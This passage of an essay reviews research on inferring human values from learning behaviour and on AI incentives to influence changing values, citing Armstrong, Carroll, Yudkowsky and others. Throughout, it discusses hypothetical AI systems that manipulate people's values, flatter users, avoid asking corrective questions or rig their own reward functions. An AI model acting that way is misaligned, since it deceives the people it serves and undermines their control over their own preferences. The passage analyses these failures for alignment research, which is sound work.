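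Later work has varied what the observer sees. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees the learner's behaviour and its internal settings after every update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses behaviour alone, but assumes that the learner takes a particular kind of gradient step, with a small learning rate that the observer knows. For a person choosing a career, nobody knows the internal settings, the update rule or the learning rate.

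### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues tested what happens when an observer is wrong about how a person learns. Their simulated people chose among four options, each of which paid 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. A robot saw the choices but not the payments, and after five choices it estimated the probabilities. If the robot had the right model of how the person learned, its estimates were better than the uniform guess it had started with for all five types of learner. If it assumed that the person already knew the best option and sometimes chose another by mistake, its estimates were worse than that guess for three of the five.

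They also let the robot overrule the person's choices over 50 rounds. The learners who did best alone were not the easiest to help. One strategy, called win-stay-lose-shift, repeats a choice if it just paid and switches if it didn't. It does badly alone because it keeps abandoning good options, but each choice shows the robot whether the previous one paid. With the robot's help, this learner fell only 3.5 payments short of always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted learner fell 3.2 short. A robot that ignored the person's learning left most types of learner worse off than no robot, and a robot using the wrong model of how the person learned often did harm too.

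Chan and colleagues also study the diner's problem, a choice between one option of known value and one uncertain option. They prove that if the person always takes whatever looks best so far and the robot always supplies what the person has asked for most, there is some chance that both settle permanently on the worse option. An AI waiter that learned to bring A without asking would make the diner's mistake harder to correct.

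The people in these experiments were simulated, so the results provide little evidence about how well such a robot would serve real people. Chan and colleagues call for research into the learning strategies people actually use.

### Broader assumptions, weaker conclusions

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing its exact learning algorithm. Their example is a service that recommends films to someone still discovering which ones they like.

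They first assume only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their last choice, but no method can reliably recover how good the other options are. This fits the earlier results, because no-regret learners include people who experiment for a fixed period and then commit, and an observer can't learn from their choices how much better one option is than another.

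An observer can learn more from a learner whose estimates converge on the truth and who chooses each option in proportion to the exponential of its estimated value. By counting how often the learner takes each option, the observer can recover the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. This works because the learner never stops making mistakes but makes larger ones less often, which reveals the size of the gaps between rewards. The learning itself only makes this information less clear at the start. The observer also has to know how sensitive the learner's choices are to value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues only conjecture some of the corresponding guarantees about predicting the learner's policy.

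The diner belongs to neither class. They lose half a unit of reward at every lunch for the rest of their life, and their estimate of B never approaches 1.0.

### Recovering the learning rule

These methods assume a learning rule and infer the rewards. Researchers who study animals control the rewards, so they can infer the learning rule instead. *Encoding priors in the brain* (2021), which models the decisions of mice in a perceptual task, cites earlier work that inferred animals' learning rules directly from data. Researchers usually fit several candidate rules to some of an animal's choices and compare how well each rule predicts the rest.

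A learning rate, for example, shows up in how quickly old rewards lose their influence on choices. Under the simple update rule, each new reward from an option multiplies the influence of its earlier rewards by 1 − α. At a rate of 0.5, a reward from three updates ago has one eighth of the influence of the latest. At a rate of 0.05, it still has 86 per cent of that influence. A long record of choices and rewards would easily distinguish animals with these two rates. But a rule that predicts choices well may not be the one the brain uses, since different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

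Outside the laboratory, an observer usually knows neither the rule nor the rewards, and an error about one can hide an error about the other. The original diner learned at a rate of 0.5, and a plate worth −0.4 lowered their estimate of B from 0.6 to 0.1. Now imagine a slower diner, who learns at 0.1 but is extremely sensitive to a bad plate, which gives them −4.4:

0.6 + 0.1 × (−4.4 − 0.6) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

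If both get a bad plate of B first, both order only A from then on. Watching them longer will not distinguish them, because neither will eat B again. Yet their reward functions differ. B is still twice as good as A on average for the hasty diner, but for the slow diner seven good plates and one bad one average (7 × 1.2 − 4.4) / 8 = 0.5, the same as A. A cook who wanted to serve their reward functions should coax the hasty diner back to B but has no reason to coax the slow one.

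The bad plate produced a surprise of −1 in the hasty diner and −5 in the slow one. If a scanner could measure the brain's surprise signal, and the two diners responded alike to ordinary surprises, we could tell them apart after a single meal.

### Strong feelings or careful choices

Another ambiguity survives any amount of observed learning. Suppose a person chooses option i with probability

P(i) = exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ)

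where β is their sensitivity, or how strongly their choices depend on their value estimates. They learn by the usual rule, Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old).

Imagine a second person whose rewards and starting estimates are all c times as large, but whose sensitivity is β/c. Their estimates begin at cQ. After an update, they are

cQ_old + α(cr − cQ_old) = c[Q_old + α(r − Q_old)] = cQ_new

so they remain c times as large after every experience. When the second person chooses, the exponent is (β/c)(cQ) = βQ, and c cancels. The two people therefore have the same probability of every choice after every possible history.

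For example, someone with estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 and a sensitivity of 3 picks the better dish about 57 per cent of the time. Someone with estimates of 6 and 5 and a sensitivity of 0.3 picks it equally often. The second person feels everything ten times as strongly as the first but chooses much less carefully.

If two people's rewards differ only in scale, an AI that serves just one of them can ignore the difference. The difference matters if the AI has to choose which of them gets the last portion, or if it combines everybody's values, as Yudkowsky and Ku propose. A brain scan alone doesn't show whose reward is larger, because a larger response in one person's dopamine neurons might mean a larger reward, or only that their neurons fire more for the same reward. Deciding between these explanations requires an assumption about how to compare brains.

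The algebra also works when c is negative. If c = −1, the second person dislikes whatever the first finds rewarding, but their sensitivity is also negative, so they favour whatever they expect to dislike. They therefore learn and choose exactly as the first person does. Hardly anyone would believe this description of a friend, but we couldn't rule it out from the friend's choices alone.

### Goals and irrationality

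*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this problem. It describes a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

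Any reward function is compatible with the policy π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π. If the observer has no other information, then whatever an AI does is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some compatible reward function.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Since anyone who has a pair can compute π from it, no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than π:

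| Reward function | Planner | What it implies about the diner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces π whatever the rewards | Has no preferences |
| 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | Wants exactly what they order, every time |
| −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Hates every order and places it for that reason |

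A sensible description is that the diner wants good food and gives up on dishes too quickly. It has to specify how quickly is too quickly and which orders count as mistakes, so it is probably longer than the absurd descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is longer, citing how much people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. They also show that every sensible pair of values and planning method has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans against those wants.

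The results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had a one-letter name. This assumption seems fair, because the designer would already have to know which pair was sensible.

Watching someone learn does not avoid the theorem. The theorem covers policies that depend on the present situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the situation can include the person's entire history. "Order B until a bad plate comes, then order A" is such a policy, and all three absurd descriptions fit it. Guo's and Jacq's methods give definite answers because they add an assumption about how the learner learns.

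Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be derived from observation alone. Jacq's assumption that the learner improves is fairly modest. It rules out the reversed twin, because the learner would be getting steadily worse by the twin's standards. But it isn't true of everybody. The diner's switch from B to A was a change for the worse, and under this assumption someone who goes from one cigarette a day to twenty would count as improving.

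### What a brain scan could add

The theorem is about behaviour, so it may not limit what brain data can reveal. Many different programs could produce the diner's orders, and a brain scan could show which of them the brain is running. If the scan showed a stored estimate of each dish and a signal that changed the estimate after a meal, it would be unreasonable to claim that the diner ordered by blind reflex.

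But simplicity only helps us find the program, and we can know the program without knowing which part of it to call a preference. In the first absurd pair, the planner can contain the diner's entire brain, including its estimates and reward signals, while the reward function is still zero.

An observer can reasonably assume that a signal is a reward if it makes people repeat what they have just done. This rules out the reading in which the diner hates every order, but it doesn't show whether the diner's low estimate of B is a false belief or a real dislike. A smoker's brain also emits the same sort of signal after a cigarette. The observer could add other assumptions, such as that preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, that people tend to regret their mistakes, or Ku's requirement of charity, which applies to a full causal model of the brain. With enough of them, perhaps only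 a few readings of the brain would remain. People presumably share many such assumptions already, since they routinely agree about what their friends want and when their friends are being foolish.

### Experiments on possible lives

Finding the limit of a person's policy requires data about experiences the person has never had. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses an extreme way to get it. Ambitious value learning means using human behaviour to infer a complete utility function for an AI to maximise, so that the AI can do better for people than they could do for themselves. To find out whether this is possible even in principle, the essay allows unlimited computing power and unlimited experiments, including putting someone in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and observing what they do.

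A reader objected that a person with different life experiences would be a different person with different values. The reply was that the experiments could start from the person as they are now, with their real memories, and add new experiences. This avoids changing the person's past, but somebody would still have to choose the course of future experience E, because even unlimited experiments would reveal only the limit π(E) for each E.

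The reader then suggested two stages. The AI would first learn how the person wants their life to go while they are working out their values, and then learn those values only from simulated lives of that kind. The essay's author pointed out that this assumes people can be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go, and the reader admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about that too.

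## Which changes of value to follow and which to discount

An AI that knew exactly what someone values today would still have to decide what to do when those values changed, and it might itself cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to order fast food, and it isn't clear which request the assistant should honour.

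The case gets harder if developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She then approves of what the assistant did, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

If an AI aims to satisfy whatever values a person currently has, it can succeed by changing those values. Fixing its aim permanently creates the opposite problem, because the AI then holds people to views they have outgrown. If Masha's parents had given her an assistant with a fixed aim when she was ten and kept kosher, it would still be keeping her meat and dairy apart, though she no longer wants that.

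### A cheap thing to want

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who gives an AI the principle "Do what I want". In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the AI scores possible outcomes like this:

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 |

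The programmer starts with a weak desire for X, which is hard to get. Suppose the AI has an even chance of getting X, for an expected score of 10. It could instead try to make the programmer strongly want Y, which might be something as common as iron atoms. That plan has a 90 per cent chance of success and an expected score of 54. Even if the AI were certain of getting X, it would score only 20.

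If the score were capped at 20 however strongly the programmer wants something, the plan to change him would score 18 and still beat 10, because the AI gains by making him want whatever it can most reliably supply. One could forbid the AI to change him at all, but Yudkowsky points out that talking to people changes them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that even asking people what they prefer can affect the answer. For example, people like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If the programmer bans only certain methods of changing him, the AI has a reason to look for one he missed.

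Yudkowsky concludes that patching a flawed design generally doesn't work. He bases this on a few cases, and some later proposals are attempts to prove him wrong. His diagnosis of the flaw is more convincing. People don't think a future is good merely because the people in it have what they want, or they would gladly let someone alter them to want iron.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky explains the fault with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first computes the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The second computes the answer to "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" The first can give a wrong answer, but any number the second displays is correct. An AI that does whatever the programmer wants, and can change what he wants, is like the second calculator.

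Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first. When they ask what is right, they are asking whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and about a thousand other things. The word "right" names this whole question, which is too long for anyone to write out. He argues in *The Meaning of Right* that this is why a pill that made him want to kill people would not make killing right.

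A person's opinions can change while the question stays fixed. Yudkowsky includes in the question the arguments that would sway him if he heard them, so his present values only approximate the answer. An argument could even change what he counts as an argument. The question remains the same because each change develops from one starting point.

On this view, human values lie partly in the current decision policy and partly in the learning process. The current brain supplies the starting point, including its dispositions to find some arguments persuasive. But the values themselves aren't among the brain's current value estimates, so finding them would require running the part of the learning process that responds to moral argument. Changes caused by the pill wouldn't count, because it alters the brain's settings without supplying an argument.

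The distinction helps with an example in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. A man raised as a Christian no longer considers that upbringing a valid influence on his morality. It still affects how he weighs considerations about abortion, though he doesn't notice, and he concludes that abortion is wrong. Yudkowsky says the man could be mistaken about his own morality, because the conclusion may come from an influence he rejects. Ku would similarly call it a distortion.

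The philosopher Richard Chappell raised a harder case, in which a man's views conflict but no argument could move him. Chappell wants to call this man mistaken by standards common to all fully reasonable agents. If the man's morality is whatever he would believe after hearing the arguments, it is hard to see what his mistake could be. Another reader worried that a sufficiently clever AI could persuade a person of anything. Yudkowsky replied that the extrapolation could not simply be whatever a superintelligence could talk someone into. That seems right, but it requires a way to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and the person's present standards may not provide one.

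The date of the scan matters here, as it does for Ku. Yudkowsky's proposal protects people from pills they take after the scan, but not from earlier pills or, in most cases, from their upbringing.

### Not asking the question

To address the incentive problem, Stuart Armstrong asked how an agent could learn new values while still acting on its old ones. His *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks morality is equally likely to favour cake or death, and it can ask a person whose answer will settle the question.

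A badly designed agent judges what it will do later by the values it has now. If it asks, it expects to end up either baking one cake or causing three deaths, and it currently gives each only half its full value:

0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. One can correct this by having the agent judge each outcome by the values it would have after hearing the answer. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks.

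But if the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. The agent avoids the question because learning that the harder task is the right one would lower its expected score. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would instead try to manipulate someone into saying "cake".

Armstrong's remedy comes from probability theory. Someone who knows what the evidence will show should believe it already. If C(u) is the claim that u is the correct set of values, then for every action a,

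E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

The agent may expect to change its mind, but none of its actions can change the average of the values it expects to end up with. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics. If an agent knew the answer would be "cake", it would have to favour cake before asking, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

An agent can meet this condition and still have a reason not to ask which option is right. Suppose it can make either three of the easier option or one of the harder, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to score 1.5. It then learns that, if it asks, a reliable person will say the harder option is right. Asking would lower its expected score to 1, so it won't ask, even though its average confidence in cake would stay at one half. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h as well. He doesn't know how to build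 an agent that satisfies this, and he suspects the condition may be too strong.

His second design compensates the agent when its values change. If it switches from values u to values v, its new score is

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

plus a constant. The agent loses what it expected to gain from having the new values and receives what it would have expected under the old ones. The formula is for changes in an agent's own values, but similar arithmetic would remove the incentive in Yudkowsky's example. If the AI expected 20 from leaving the programmer alone and 60 from changing him, the change would now be worth 60 − 60 + 20 = 20.

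That makes the AI indifferent to changing the programmer, so it would not try to avoid changing him by accident. Armstrong also notes that such an agent would sacrifice anything it might value after the switch for a tiny gain before it. He wants the agent to accept legitimate changes and resist all others, which means someone has to specify which changes are legitimate.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

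*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the difference between learning and steering more exact. In its example, a child is deciding whether to value a career as a banker or as a doctor, and will adopt the goal recommended by the first parent it asks. Being a banker is easier and scores 10 by the banker's standard, while being a doctor scores only 1 by the doctor's.

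Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, the child simply learns what it is. Armstrong and colleagues call this process *uninfluenceable*, because it uncovers a fact that the child's actions can't affect. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

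An intermediate case shows why it isn't enough to stop an agent from rigging the average of its possible rewards. A coin toss decides whether the agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so swapping doesn't change the average. But the agent will still swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

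Yudkowsky's first calculator is uninfluenceable and the second is riggable. With human values, it is hard to find a fact that the AI's actions cannot change. If a person's reflection could settle on either of two ideals depending on whom they talk to first, an AI that arranges the conversations can choose the ideal, which puts it in the child's position. Its designers could make it follow whatever the person would have concluded without its help, but then it could not help them reach a better conclusion.

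### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues test that option and seven others. In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and the learned settings discussed earlier. The AI's actions can change θ. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which represents how the person would judge events while in that state and is distinct from the innate reward function.

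Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob now scores each exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at 100. Three exposures therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, an AI that maximizes the sum of his scores, each given at the time of the exposure, will convert him. The candidate objectives differ in whether they count the judgement of Bob before his conversion, after it, or both.

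| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob if there is enough time |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in the starting values |
| Natural shifts | That of the selves they would have become without the AI | Gives up on improvement that needs the AI |
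| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, for one step only | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | That of one chosen self | Someone must choose the self |
| Unambiguous desirability | That of every self they could become | May allow nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the first three. Recommender systems trained on clicks add up reactions as they happen. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually collects a person's judgment after they have read the answer, which can reward a model for flattering them. Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition among the privileged objectives.

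Judging everything by a person's starting values is not a safe way to remove an AI's incentive to change people. In a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition can encourage him until he succeeds. Achieving the ambition changes his values, and he now hates being a poet and scores each further step at −10. The AI keeps him at it because it still serves his original ambition.

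Changing the AI's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it may favour clickbait because it ignores the resulting loss of trust. A system that plans further ahead can account for that loss, but it also has time to benefit from converting Bob.

The last objective requires every self the person could become to find the AI's plan at least as good as doing nothing. An AI that only found Bob a cheaper electricity contract would probably pass, since he would like the saving whatever he thought about conspiracies, but one that taught him anything controversial would probably fail. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful plan passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

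They also note that the same mathematics can describe a different case. Suppose Bob has depression and hates his first session of therapy, but comes to value the sessions greatly. The scores could again be −100 and 100, yet many people would want the AI to encourage him to go. Any rule that uses only the scores and the possible transitions must treat the two Bobs alike. To treat them differently, an AI needs to know something about how therapy and conspiracy theories each change people.

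Later work has enlarged the problem more than it has solved it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends it from one user to a population, where the effects also depend on who influences whom. Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as control over how people's preferences develop, and want those preferences to stay coherent, grounded in evidence, free from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They point out that schools and health services already shape preferences on purpose, for instance by teaching tolerance or treating addiction. Kanwal and Tran's aims are sensible, but an AI can't apply them until someone says what distinguishes teaching from manipulation.

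### Who controls the change

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI must avoid both causing illegitimate changes of value and preventing legitimate ones. For her, legitimacy depends on how the change comes about, whatever the new value is. She compares two people who end up with the same harmless taste for jazz. One is a man who is bored by jazz, suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening until he loves it. The other is a woman whose cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it.

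Ammann's provisional explanation is that the man directs the process himself and could slow it, stop it or turn back. The woman may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then undermines her ability to leave. A recommendation system that fills someone's evenings with jazz videos falls between these cases.

This criterion favours the learning process as a target, though only the parts of it that a person can steer. It rules out indoctrination. It also explains what goes wrong in addiction, where someone may choose the first cigarette but find by the hundredth that they can't easily stop. It fits ordinary upbringing less well, because a three-year-old doesn't direct how her parents teach her to share. One could ask instead whether an upbringing leaves the child able to question it later, as Masha's evidently did.

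People can also have good reasons to give up the power to turn back. A smoker who knows he would leave a clinic on the second day might check into one that he can't leave for two weeks. His earlier consent seems to make the change acceptable, so an acceptable change can't require control at every moment.

A change that nobody directs may be noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) proposes treating changes in a person's answers to moral questions differently depending on their cause. Training could give more weight to later answers that reflect fuller deliberation, but it should be robust to answers that simply fluctuate. The two can look the same in a short record of answers, so developers would need to know why the person's answers changed.

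### What a person endorses now

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a way to test whether a desire is a person's own without knowing its history. In a 1971 essay, he describes two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants some other desire to govern what he does. The other is happy with his craving and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the second man makes the desire his own by endorsing it, no matter how he came to endorse it.

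This test favours the present policy as a target, but gives special weight to a person's wishes about their own desires. An AI that used it would help the unwilling addict quit and leave the willing one alone. It would respect the parts of an upbringing that the adult endorses and discount the parts the adult has come to regret.

But thorough indoctrination passes this test, since brainwashed people can approve of their brainwashing, and so does the later Alice, who approves of her new attitude to food. An AI that followed whatever people endorsed would still have an incentive to change them, as long as it changed what they endorsed too. Requiring the *earlier* self to approve the change would prevent this, but it would also block much ordinary growth. At fifteen, for example, Masha would not have approved of becoming an atheist.

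*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, includes instructions for deciding whether a conversation has distorted the user's values. These rely partly on the user's endorsement. A change doesn't count as distortion if the user thinks about the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result authentically represents their values, or if the AI corrects a factual mistake and the user's values adjust naturally. Requiring reflection makes this test better than endorsement alone, but someone reading a transcript can still tell that a user feels sure of a new view more easily than they can tell why.

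### Two philosophers with the same values

Alfred Mele devised a case to show what Frankfurt's test leaves out. Ann is an unusually hard-working philosopher, and her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires experts to study Ann and then brainwash Beth, without her knowledge, into having Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her devotion to philosophy, she endorses it wholeheartedly.

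Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both women. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth isn't, because the experts bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. John Christman reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a person would have resisted the process that produced a desire if they had paid attention to that process. Because brainwashing could make its victims approve of it, he adds that the process must not have impaired the person's ability to reflect on it.

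How a person came to hold her values therefore matters even when her present values don't reveal it. If the experts did their work perfectly, a scan would find the same values in both women, so an AI would need to know how those values were produced to tell them apart. This counts against taking the present policy alone as the target. It doesn't support taking the whole learning process either, since the experts may have used Beth's ordinary learning rule to condition her. The target should depend on which influences worked through her own judgement.

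Indoctrination fails on both accounts if it bypasses or disables a person's judgement. Upbringing is easier for Mele to accept than for Christman. A defender of Mele can say that parents don't bypass a toddler's capacity to assess values, because she doesn't have one yet. Christman's test depends on what an older child or adult would think of the process, and Masha might object to some of her upbringing. The verdict on addiction depends on how it began. A man whose dealer secretly got him addicted has good reason to object, but one who took heroin knowing exactly what it would do to him might not have resisted the process at all.

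It is less clear what an AI should do for Beth after the dean has brainwashed her. She loves her work, and an AI that restored her old values against her will would be doing what the dean did. Mele's case gives an AI a strong reason not to brainwash anyone, but a weaker reason to ignore the wishes of someone others have already brainwashed. The AI could tell Beth what happened and let her decide what to do. If the AI itself had changed her, it should get no credit for satisfying her new values, because that credit would have given it a reason to change her.

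### Working towards a value one doesn't have

The accounts so far barely cover people who set out to change. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers someone who takes a music class because she suspects that classical music is worth more than she can yet hear in it. She wants more from the class than a grade, but she can't fully explain what, because she hasn't yet learned to appreciate the music. Callard says such a person acts on *proleptic* reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value and the expectation of grasping it better.

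Callard's account favours the limit of a person's policy more than the other criteria do, because the student regards the listener she hopes to become as a better judge of music than she is now. It favours only a limit that she is working towards. Under Frankfurt's test, an AI could support her wish to appreciate music. Callard's account also gives the AI a reason to treat her present boredom as provisional.

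Callard's account explains why recovering from an addiction can be a person's own project even while the craving remains. It doesn't support the addiction in the same way, since people rarely take up heroin to understand its value better. Young children don't choose the values their parents teach them, but as they grow up they can take over the work of learning those values, as when a girl made to learn the violin begins to practise for herself. Indoctrination is harder to exclude, because a recruit to a cult may also feel that she is slowly coming to see something precious, and she can't yet check whether it has any value.

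Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their first preference was weak or uncertain. An aspirant like the music student usually starts with a preference that is both. After two years of concerts, she can't be certain whether she loves the music because she has learned to hear it, because she has put so much effort into it, or for both reasons. An AI trying to tell these apart could check whether she notices more in a new symphony than she used to, since pride in her effort wouldn't help her hear more.

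### A vote among past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for changing selves I*, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consult how much they value staying dry, but someone deciding whether to have a child may expect the child to change what they value. Richard Pettigrew addresses this problem in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He proposes that people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted average, so they don't have to pick out the right self.

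Suppose a woman's selves score her options out of ten as follows. The future self in each column is the one that the choice would produce.

| Self | Having a child | Not having a child |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 9 | 3 |
| Present | 4 | 8 |
| Future | 10 | 7 |

If the present and future selves each have half the weight and the past self has none, having a child scores 7 and not having one scores 7.5. If the past self gets a tenth of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, having a child scores 7.2 and not having one scores 7.05, so the choice reverses. The example assumes that all three selves score on the same scale, which is as hard to establish as it would be for three different people.

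Pettigrew argues that past selves can deserve some weight because the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. This is plausible for a woman who spent her twenties saving for a family, but less so for Masha, whose fifteen-year-old self would help decide whether she may eat a cheeseburger.

Under this proposal, a person's earlier and later policies count alongside the present one, so there is no single target. The results for upbringing, indoctrination and addiction depend on how the policies are weighted. A childhood faith keeps some influence if past selves count. A future self who is a contented cult member or addict also counts if the person's choice would create that self.

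Pettigrew's theory is for people making their own decisions, and it would need changes before an AI could use it. Bob scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 before the AI converts him and at 100 afterwards. If leaving him alone scores 0 and each self judges one exposure, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone whenever the converted Bob has more than half the weight. If the conversion made him value exposure even more, it would score higher at a lower weight too, so the AI would have a reason to make him a fanatic. The designers could give no weight to any self that the AI had produced by manipulation, but they would first have to decide whether Bob's therapy counts as manipulation.
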